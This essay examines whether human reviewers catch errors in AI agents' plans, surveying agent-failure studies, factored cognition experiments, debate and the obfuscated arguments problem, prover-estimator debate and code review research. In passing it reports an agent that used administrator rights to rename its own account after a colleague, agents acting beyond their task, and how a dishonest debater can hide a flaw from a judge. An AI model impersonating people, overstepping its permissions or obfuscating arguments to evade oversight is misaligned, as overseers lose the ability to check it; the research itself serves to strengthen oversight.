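# Reviewing an AI agent's plan step by step: do human reviewers catch the errors?

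## What it means to review an agent's plan step by step

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. Agents make mistakes, and some of their actions move money or delete files, so a common safeguard is to show a person the work in small pieces and ask them to approve each one. This works only if reviewers find the errors and leave the sound pieces alone.

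Take an everyday request. A woman asks an agent to pay off her credit card from her current account and to tell her what the next bill will be. The agent answers with a plan, which is the ordered list of steps that it proposes before it acts:

1. Log in to the bank's website.
2. Look up the outstanding balance on the card.
3. Check that the current account covers it.
4. Transfer that amount from the current account to the card.
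5. Find the next bill and report its amount and due date.

Step 2 ends in a subgoal, an intermediate result that someone can state and check on its own. Here it is the card's balance, say £640, which she can compare with her last statement. A checkpoint is a point at which the agent stops and waits for a person to approve, edit or reject. The obvious place for one here is just before step 4. A permission prompt is a checkpoint for a single action, such as one transfer or one computer command. The agent also leaves a trace, the record of its steps, reasons and observations, which a reviewer can read along the way or at the end.

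### Before, during and after

The woman can review the work at three moments, and she knows different things at each. Before execution she has only the plan. She loses very little by objecting then, because nothing has happened yet, but step 4 refers to "that amount", which does not exist yet. During execution, a checkpoint can show her the actual figure and both accounts, though she has to be there when the agent stops. After execution she has the whole trace, including the bank's confirmation, but the money has already gone.

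Undoing the damage afterwards is often difficult. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. They judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. They also point out that in current software a restored agent can repeat actions that have already gone through, including payments, which for the credit card would mean paying twice.

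### Why length matters

A five-step plan is easy to read, but agents now take on much longer work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

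Estimates of how fast AI time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that carries over to the newest tasks, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

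Even at the low end of that range, a reviewer faces more than a working day of skilled work, and a model by definition fails half of the tasks at its horizon. Models may also do worse on work outside the benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

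*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment needed to complete it. This is different from the number of hours the task would take a human. A long-horizon task is hard to review because it has many steps and they depend on one another, so an early mistake can spoil later ones.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied when agents start to fail as tasks require more steps. They took tasks in four settings (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) and lengthened them in a controlled way, either by inserting further necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They measured length as the fewest actions needed to complete the task, so an agent's wasted actions didn't count. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight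 actions. Over more than 3,100 runs, the success rate held steady or declined gently at first, then collapsed. It collapsed after very few additions on web tasks and later on operating-system and database tasks. The published curves come from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models. The drop presumably comes later with current models, but the pattern matters more here than where it occurs.

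The same team sorted the failures into seven types. An agent can miss a change in its environment, misunderstand the instruction, act on a false assumption or plan badly. It can also repeat or build on its own earlier mistake, overlook a constraint that is still in its memory, or lose early information that no longer fits there. These last problems are rare in short tasks. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed well with a human annotator's on 40 runs. The paper presents planning errors and forgetting as the main bottlenecks. The case for planning errors looks stronger, because memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together made up only 27.5% of the failures across all task lengths. Planning errors also tend to come early and affect every later step, which is a reason to review the plan before the agent starts.

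### The case for dividing the work

Reviewers have less to remember when they check work in smaller pieces. To check one transfer, a reviewer has to keep an amount and two accounts in mind. To check a trace of several hundred steps, the reviewer would have to remember near the end what the agent found near the beginning. Research on factored cognition studies the extreme case, in which each piece of a problem goes to someone who sees only that piece.

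Dividing the work should also help to locate the fault, and the 95 failed runs give this some support. Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length, so someone working backwards from the failure often has to search through much of the run. Human labellers of one of the underlying collections had marked a decisive mistake in each run. In 37 of 88 cases, Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the origin earlier than the labellers had, usually because the plan or an early list of facts contained the wrong assumption. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7.

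However, the same analysis lists human review among the controls that would have reached the error in only 31 of the 95 runs, and never as the most direct one. An independent judge who read the evidence that the agents left unused would have reached the error in 70. These are an AI model's judgements about what would have helped, since nobody reran the agents with a reviewer in place. The model was Claude, and the paper reports no check of its labels by human annotators beyond a comparison with the existing marks.

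The remaining argument for checkpoints is that they let a person stop the agent before it does harm. This can take few stops, as in the run in a simulated software company that Wang, Wen and colleagues use as their running example. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited for a reply for 81 turns, until the run ended. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only renaming the account and messaging the wrong person changed anything outside the agent, so two permission prompts would have covered both.

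### Five kinds of error

How much a reviewer can find depends on the type of error. The credit card example illustrates five types.

| Error | In the credit card task | Could someone who sees one step at a time notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong step | The agent pays from the savings account | Yes, if she remembers which account she named |
| A missing step | Nothing in the plan checks that the current account covers the payment | No, because there is no step to look at |
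| Sound steps that are wrong in combination | One step pays the balance today and another schedules an automatic payment of the same debt | No, unless the display of each step includes the other |
| A wrong reading of the goal | The agent takes "pay off" to mean the minimum payment | Only with her own request beside the step |
| An execution that departs from a sound plan | The plan is to pay £640 and the agent enters £64 | Not in the plan, but at a checkpoint that shows the figure |

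Step-by-step review is best suited to catching wrong steps, though even these can require knowledge from outside the step. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that changed the permissions on every file when its task was to change only some. Anyone who can read the command can see that it affects every file. They also describe an agent that wrote database queries on the assumption that every table has a creation-date column. A reviewer who does not know the database cannot detect this error from the query alone, because the query looks ordinary.

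To find a missing step, a reviewer needs a rough plan of their own to compare with the agent's. In another database example, an agent built an early table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis used that table. Even if every later step were correct as written, the totals would still be too high.

Combinations of steps often go wrong because of their order. An agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished, and then the transfer failed. Deleting an old backup is a normal last step in such a job, and a reviewer who saw only that step might well approve it. The renamed chat account is a less clear case. Wang, Wen and colleagues hold that the damage there came from how the steps connect, and that no single step is a familiar model error. That seems only half right, because a reviewer who saw only the request to rename an administrator's account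 after a colleague would have had good reason to refuse it.

An agent that has misread the goal may still produce a plan that looks coherent. One agent, asked to show "churned" users, meaning customers who have left, counted everyone who had not logged in for 30 days, although the company had its own definition. The person who made the request is best placed to notice this kind of error, and a colleague who approves the plan on her behalf may have no way to recognize it.

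A reviewer who approves a plan in advance cannot catch the agent's later departures from it. One shopping agent set a filter for new goods only, then put a refurbished item in the basket after browsing for a long time. A later checkpoint helps if it shows the reviewer the item itself. If it shows only the agent's description of what it is doing ("adding the chosen headphones"), the reviewer is approving the plan again and learns nothing about how the agent carried it out.

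### Detection rate and false alarms

Reviewers' performance is measured by their detection rate, which is the share of real errors they find, and by their false alarms, which are objections to sound steps. Both measures are needed because a reviewer who objects to everything has a perfect detection rate. Reviewers can also err in the opposite direction by accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, which is called overreliance. Reviewing also takes time. How confident or in control reviewers feel is separate from all of these.

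Suppose, for example, that a plan has 20 steps, and that each step independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%, so 33% of plans contain at least one error. If reviewers catch half of the wrong steps and correct those, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and getting through, so 18% of plans (1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>) still pass with an error. If one justified objection instead sends the whole plan back to be redone, about 15% of plans pass this first review with an error.

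Suppose also that the reviewers wrongly object to 5% of sound steps. They would then object to at least one step in 64% of sound 20-step plans (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). In 100 plans, an average of 40 of the 2,000 steps are wrong. The reviewers catch 20 of those and raise 98 false alarms among the 1,960 sound steps. Only about one objection in six is justified, and a reviewer who keeps finding that her objections were mistaken may well start approving steps with little scrutiny.

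The problem is worse for longer plans. At the same error rate, 87% of 100-step plans contain an error. If reviewers catch half of the wrong steps, 63% of all 100-step plans still pass with at least one. To lower that to the shorter plan's 18%, reviewers would have to catch nine in ten wrong steps.

Errors are not fully independent, because one can lead to others. In 74 of the 95 failed runs, the agents kept a corrupted piece of information and used it again. If errors cluster like this while the average rate stays at 2% per step, fewer than 33% of 20-step plans contain an error, but those that do contain several. The error rate probably isn't constant either. At a constant 2%, success would decline smoothly, from 90% at 5 steps to 67% at 20 and 36% at 50. The success rate of the agents that Wang, Bai and colleagues tested held up at first and then dropped sharply, which suggests that each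 added step becomes riskier as the task grows.

A reviewer's performance is not independent from step to step either, because attention may fade over a long series of approvals. Some errors are obvious to every reviewer and others to none, which limits what extra reviewers can add. Assuming independence, a second reviewer who catches half of what the first missed brings the 18% down to under 10%. If both miss the same difficult errors, the second barely lowers it.

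The calculation also counts a misreported due date and a double payment as one error each. It assumes that every error is in an individual step where a reviewer could object to it, which isn't true of a missing step or a bad combination of steps. A reviewer who sees one step at a time might catch almost none of those errors, however carefully they read.

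## Judging an argument one step at a time: the factored cognition experiments

Before AI agents produced long plans to review, researchers used arguments to test reviewers who see one step at a time. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can reach a judgement too large for any one person by combining many small judgements.

Factored cognition grew out of the work of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, who wanted to train AI systems on questions whose answers no person could check alone. His method is called iterated amplification, and Beth Barnes, who worked on the problem with him, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). A developer trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on a larger problem by handing parts of it to that model, and the developer trains a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together.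 After enough rounds, one model should do the work of a huge team of copies of that person, each with one small task.

The method depends on how well such a team would do, which nobody knew. Ought, a non-profit research group with Christiano on its board, set out to learn this from experiments with people. Andreas Stuhlmüller presented the project in a 2018 series of talks titled *Factored Cognition*.

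The team's verdict is right only if each person judges their own piece correctly, the pieces together entail the whole, and nobody lacks information that only someone else can see. Suppose three people check the credit card payment. One compares the £640 balance with the bank's page, another confirms that the transfer is for £640, and the third decides from those two verdicts alone whether the agent did the job properly. The team fails if the first person misreads the page. It also fails if both verdicts are right but the bank has already scheduled an automatic payment of the same debt, because the verdicts then don't show whether the agent did the job properly. And it fails if the customer wrote earlier that she wanted to keep £500 in her current account and nobody on the team saw that message.

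### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested the hypothesis on claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations. A different expert picked out quotations that counted against each step.

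Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. None of the judges saw the review itself. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with an average of 4.2 steps per argument and about 7.5 judgements per step.

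People who saw a claim with no evidence guessed no better than chance. With the arguments they did better, but how much better depended on how Ought combined the judgements of each step:

| When a step fails | False claims rejected | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Practically the lowest judgement is below 23% | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |
| The 25th percentile of the judgements is below 50% | 16 of 25 | 12 of 24 |
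| The median judgement is below 75% | 21 of 25 | 18 of 24 |

Under the rule in the top row, one sceptical judge is usually enough to get a claim rejected. This rule caught 96% of the false claims but also rejected 58% of the true ones. Ought chose it after seeing the data, so these figures overstate how well the method works. With the other two rules, the judges rejected true claims almost as often as false ones.

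The extra layer of subclaims, which tests decomposition, made no clear difference. When judges saw only the main claim with a few quotations, the best rule rejected 24 of 26 false claims and 16 of 25 true ones. Some judges of the longer arguments had also seen more text, which should have helped them.

Ought found that in eight of the nine false claims that got through under the middle rule, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of its politics. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutting expert could not point out the gap because the rules allowed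 only quotations, and no quotation could show that evidence was missing.

Lost context caused other errors. Two quotations from a film review called the film's activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim that they were high-school students. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the relevant remarks were too scattered to fit in a 200-character quotation. Six of the twelve true claims that failed rested on similarly scattered, indirect evidence. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the twelve failures.

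Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Ought proposed better instructions, rebuttals in the critic's own words and smaller steps. Smaller steps would make each judgement easier, but they would also make the argument longer and give judges more chances to reject a sound step, and false alarms were already the larger problem. The experiment was exploratory, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited short arguments. It shows that people who see one step can detect some bad arguments, but it gives little reason to think that they would do so reliably with a hundred steps.

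### Books in parts and solutions in steps

OpenAI used the same idea on a larger scale to train models. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, taught a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. Their software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries until there was one for the whole book. Human labellers wrote sample summaries and chose the better of two. They did not have to read the book, which would have taken over 12 hours. Reading and summarising a book took more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

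The labellers judged each summary only against the text directly below it. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of summaries by the model, so a labeller had no reason to object to a faithful summary of a mistaken summary. When other labellers read 40 new books in full and rated the final summaries, they gave clearly lower marks than the summaries at any single level had received. A few final summaries were as good as human-written ones (over 5% scored 6 out of 7), but the average was well below that standard.

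The errors can start when the model reads a passage without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that small signs of growing love or resentment may run through a whole novel, each too minor for any one summary to include. Better judging of single passages would not solve this problem. They thought it would help to let labellers consult the original text when a summary seemed confusing, but their models could not take in enough text at once. Someone reviewing an agent's work can often consult the original by opening the web page or file behind a step.

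Mathematics suits step-by-step judgement much better, because a solution is right if every step in it is right. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions by a model based on GPT-4. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. Unlike Ought's judges, they saw the problem and all the earlier steps.

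The researchers also gave labellers the correct final answer, and about 86% of the solutions in the collection ended in a wrong one, so labellers usually knew there was a mistake to find. To get the job, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test problems. Someone reviewing an agent's plan has no answer key, and most of the steps are probably fine.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a model that picks the best of many solutions. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers. The labels were therefore good enough to train on, but a reviewer needs to be more accurate, because training averages out individual mistakes across hundreds of thousands of labels, while a reviewer has only one plan to judge.

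Both projects used models that are now several generations old, and much of the later work tries to do without human labellers. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *FormalJudge* (2026) divides the task of judging an agent's run in a similar way. Language models answer small yes-or-no questions about what happened, and a formal checker works out whether the answers imply that the run was safe. The checker handles the logic of combining the answers, but the method misses any relevant fact that the questions don't cover.

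Agents' steps are harder to label correctly than steps in mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of agents that search for information, and its research team agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 runs. A separate comparison with a leading AI model's labels found almost perfect agreement on final answers and moderate agreement on searches, but agreement on intermediate reasoning was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement on reasoning to how subjective it is to judge whether a piece of reasoning adds something useful.

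### Newer experiments with people

Two experiments from 2026 used human judges again. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, was least confident. The model split each question into subtasks and answered them. People then answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and they could see its proposed answers. The model combined all the subtask answers into a final answer.

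Compared with people who had no help, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, by 18 on expert-level exam questions and by 10 on factual questions that require a search. These gains were measured on few questions, about 30 each for the texts and the searches and 15 for the exam, and may be partly due to the model that put the pieces together. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, splitting the questions made no difference. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model divided them by what the conversation was about, so no subtask involved checking whether anyone was being deceptive. In Ought's experiment, too, the piece that mattered was missing, though each judge could do good work on the others.

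In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) directly tested how well people find errors. They showed 50 people a model's reasoning on short arithmetic, fact-finding and logic problems in six formats, and planted a single error in some versions. One format was a plain sequence of steps, another stated a plan and then carried it out, and another worked through a list of subproblems. People preferred the plan and subproblem formats, but they detected and located errors better in the plain sequence. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and to high trust with little willingness to check.

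This is awkward for anyone who designs a plan display by asking users what they like. The result doesn't settle whether dividing long work helps, because the problems averaged fewer than four steps and participants had little to remember. The comparison is also uneven because, in the fact-finding problems, the researchers could plant errors cleanly in only two of the formats, one of which was the list of subproblems. They therefore also report the results for each type of problem separately.

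Nobody has a general rule for which work divides well, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists this as an open question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some pieces of a difficult judgement stay difficult after it is split. Its example is deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake can undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Splitting is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

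### One flaw in a hundred steps

So far, judges have failed because they missed a flaw in the piece in front of them or because the pieces left something out. They can also fail on a long argument when neither happens. Researchers found this problem while studying debate, a method that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. In the version relevant here, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns one small statement, and the person judges only that statement. Nobody has to check the whole argument, as long as the honest debater knows where the flaw in the other side's argument is.

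Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 on debates about physics problems with people in all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises under these conditions:

1. The conclusion is false, and both debaters know it.
2. Only a few steps of the argument are wrong, but they are enough to invalidate it.
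3. The argument has so many steps that random checks are unlikely to hit a wrong one.
4. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong. The honest one can say only that each has a small chance of it.
5. Some honest arguments for true conclusions are just as long, and they too collapse if a few steps are wrong.
6. A debater who defends an honest argument can't convince the judge that a critic would have found a flaw if there were one.

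The judge then sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater says that the argument is sound, the other says that it must contain a mistake, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. The judge will therefore either accept false conclusions by trusting such arguments or reject true ones by distrusting them.

A 100-step version of their simplest example illustrates this. It uses a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but no published method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater argues that the number is prime. He divides the possible divisors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges, and each step of his argument states that a different range contains no divisor. If all 100 statements were true, the number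 would be prime.

In fact 99 are true and one is false, because the smaller factor must be in one of the ranges. If he chooses the ranges so that each is equally likely to contain it, the honest debater can only say that every step has a 1% chance of being wrong. She would have to factor the number to name the false one. A judge who could verify ten random steps would have a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw, finding no error in ten steps would lower the chance of a flaw only from 50% to 47%.

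Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone in practice, since a judge can learn to distrust arguments with such an odd structure. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and a debater can produce such arguments by a general method. He picks a related statement that has about an even chance of being true if his conclusion is false. He then argues that the statement is true and that it implies his conclusion. At least one of these two claims must be wrong, and he doesn't need to know which. In a formal version, where exactly one is wrong, he can split each claim again in the same way, and after seven rounds he has 128 statements, one of which is false.

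The honest arguments were no easier to judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two, each with about 30 statements that covered less than half of the argument. They say a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single statement, and call this probably unreasonable. That much confidence looks out of reach for judges like Ought's, who disagreed so much about single steps.

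Shorter arguments are not always available. An AI system may reach an answer through reasoning that people can't follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check may have too many steps for the system to write out. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite several flaws. They doubt that many important decisions have arguments of either kind.

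### Asking the critic to estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and indicates whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the next claim, and the process repeats until a person judges a final, small subclaim.

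The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it has correctly named the direction of that error. The estimator loses the same number of points. In each round before the last, the error is the gap between the estimator's earlier estimate for a claim and the value implied by its new estimates for the subclaims. In the last round, it is the gap between the estimate and the person's verdict.

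In the factoring argument, the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which step is false either, so the one it picks is almost certainly true, and the estimate is off by one percentage point. If the prover divides that range into another 100, the next error is at most a hundredth of a point, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always limit a dishonest prover to a small average gain, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. But that effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to split the argument into a few pieces at a time.

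They compare the protocol to code review. Reviewers often can't find a bug by reading the code, but they can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the programmer can't produce enough evidence, the code doesn't pass, even if nobody has shown what is wrong with it.

The drawback is that some sound arguments fail. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary for the conclusion. A dishonest estimator can give each step a 1% chance of error and treat the errors as mutually exclusive, so that they add up to certainty that the conclusion is wrong. Whichever step the honest prover picks, it can show only that the estimate is off by one percentage point. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that the argument is stable, which means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from its true answer, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing,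 where ρ is a small number. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, so it doesn't meet this assumption.

Arguments that pool many pieces of evidence do much better. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, critics have to overturn a quarter of the positive studies before the majority disappears, and ρ is 4. Only honest provers need stability. When an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects a true claim but still gives a dishonest prover no advantage, so instability causes false alarms without weakening the detection of false claims. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. A revision dated July 2026, with three more authors, corrects it.

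The guarantee holds on average, and it takes the person's verdict in the last round as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human error as an unsolved problem. Experiments with human judges suggest that it is a serious one, though they tested ordinary debates and not this protocol:

- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% after a debate between two AI systems, and fell from 63% to 56% after advice from only one. Sceptics did about equally well either way.
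- *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a 2024 experiment by Rein in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code. The findings were mostly negative.
- In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about short mystery stories. Of the 196 written explanations from debates in which one side used a biased argument, 62% came from judges who had sided with it. No type of reasoning that judges gave protected them.

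### How a plan differs from an argument

An agent's plan contains an implicit argument that its steps will get the user what she asked for and change nothing else for the worse. Barnes and Christiano make a similar connection. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, they want it to state those consequences so that a supervisor can judge them too. But the steps of a plan are actions rather than claims, which changes what a reviewer can do.

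An argument is already right or wrong when the judge reads it, but whether a step in a plan is right may depend on what the agent finds while carrying it out, such as the balance on the credit card. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not as clear-cut as that of a step in mathematics, and that developers have to estimate it from how things turn out. Several plans may also be equally good, so a reviewer who would have chosen another has not necessarily found an error.

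A plan can survive a false step that would ruin a proof. For example, an agent that tries a broken link can read the error message and look for another. In the terms of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, plans with such fallbacks are more stable. But while a proof succeeds if every step is valid, a plan can achieve its goal and still cause problems elsewhere. An agent can pay off the right card with the right amount but empty the account, so the rent payment bounces the next day.

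The most useful difference is that a reviewer can choose which steps of a plan to check. The flaw may be anywhere, but the steps that can do damage are often easy to recognise, because they send, pay, delete or publish something. This doesn't help when the damage is a wrong answer. An agent that builds a sales forecast in 100 steps on one bad assumption may never take a dangerous action, so the reviewer still has to search the steps for the flaw.

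## Code review: whether smaller changes help reviewers find defects

Code is more like an agent's plan than an argument is, because it consists of instructions for a computer to carry out. Programmers routinely review one another's code before it takes effect, and review guidelines often advise keeping each change small. Researchers have tested parts of that advice in experiments where they knew how many errors the code contained.

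A programmer who wants to alter a shared program submits a change, known as a pull request on the code-sharing website GitHub. The reviewer sees the altered files, usually in alphabetical order, with the old lines on the left and the new ones on the right. She can comment on any line before accepting the change or asking for corrections.

The experiments mostly count functional defects, which make a program behave incorrectly. For example, a shop's program gives no discount to customers at membership level 2, although its documentation promises them 10%. Researchers separately count suggested improvements, such as clearer names or tidier structure. They usually plant the defects themselves, because they need to know the total number of defects to calculate a detection rate.

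### Detection rates in small and large changes

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli), 50 people, nearly all of them professional developers, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. The last column shows the average reviewing time divided by the number of lines shown.

| Change | Lines shown | Defects | Share found | Time per line |
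|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 59% | 16 seconds |
| Large, mostly restructuring | 490 | 9 | 35% | 3 seconds |
| Large, new search feature | 233 | 10 | 35% | 7 seconds |

The changes contained different defects, so the team also compared how often reviewers found one type, in which one part of the program passes two values to another part in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of 50 reviewers noticed the swap. The restructuring change contained two swaps, and of the 25 people who reviewed it before the other large change, 9 found the first and 8 found the second. To notice a swap, a reviewer has to compare two places in the code. People with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, found somewhat more of the defects that required such comparisons, but working memory made no difference for other defects.

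These gaps are large, but no one in the experiment reviewed a large change that had been split up. The small change was a different piece of work, and it always came first. Reviewers also spent about five times as long on each of its lines as on those of the restructuring change. They probably spent part of that time getting used to the review tool, and much of the restructuring only moved code around. Still, of all the factors Baum and colleagues measured, total reviewing time best predicted how many defects a person found. They could not tell whether the large changes had overloaded reviewers or whether reviewers had made less effort. If reviewers had made less effort, splitting the 490 lines into 16 small pieces would help only if they gave each piece the same care as the small change. At 16 seconds per line, that would take over two hours, compared with the 24 minutes they spent.

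Records of real reviews fit the same pattern. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect when the change touched more directories, and more likely to catch it when the review took longer. But changes that touch many directories may also contain defects that are harder to find.

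### The same change, whole and split

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when reviewers get the same code in one piece or in two. They recruited 28 people: 12 professional developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. The program was a version of Pac-Man with about 3,000 lines, and participants first added three features to it to become familiar with the code.

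They then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. The change gave one of the game's enemies its behaviour and, as an unrelated second part, moved code that all the enemies used into one place. Half of the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each. Everyone could open the rest of the program, so unlike the judges in Ought's experiment, they could look up whatever they were missing.

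| Outcome | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average reviewing time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Splitting a change into smaller ones did not raise the detection rate, which was 48% for reviewers who saw the whole change and 40% for those who saw it split. The measurement is rough because each group had only 14 people. The scores are compatible with an effect anywhere from a loss of about 26 percentage points to a gain of about 12.

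Both groups understood the purpose of the change about equally well. Reviewers with two pull requests said the change was better structured and did not cover too many features at once, but they found it no easier to understand or navigate.

The study's main positive result, the drop in false alarms, is based on seven comments. Six people who reviewed the unsplit change raised a false alarm, compared with one who reviewed the split change. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The result also depends on how the first author classified the comments. People with the split change suggested many more improvements, and about eight of these suggestions concerned how the code functioned, compared with two in the other group. If a few of the eight had been classified as false alarms, most of the difference would have disappeared.

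Splitting a change might still help, plausibly because it leads reviewers to look at related code. Screen recordings showed that people with two pull requests opened related files before judging the code more often than people with the unsplit change. One reviewer of the unsplit change wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method. Looking at the other classes would have shown that they used it too. Di Biase and colleagues think this search for context explains the difference between the groups, but their counts only partly support that, because three of the six false alarms about the unsplit change came from people who had looked for context first.

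### What fewer false alarms are worth

Suppose splitting cuts false alarms by five sixths and doesn't change how many errors reviewers catch. In the earlier example of 100 plans with 20 steps each, reviewers caught 20 of the 40 wrong steps and objected to 98 sound ones. With splitting, they would object to about 16 sound ones, so more than half of their objections would be justified instead of one in six. The agent's developers would spend less time on needless corrections. But reviewers would still miss the other 20 wrong steps, so just as many plans would go ahead with an error.

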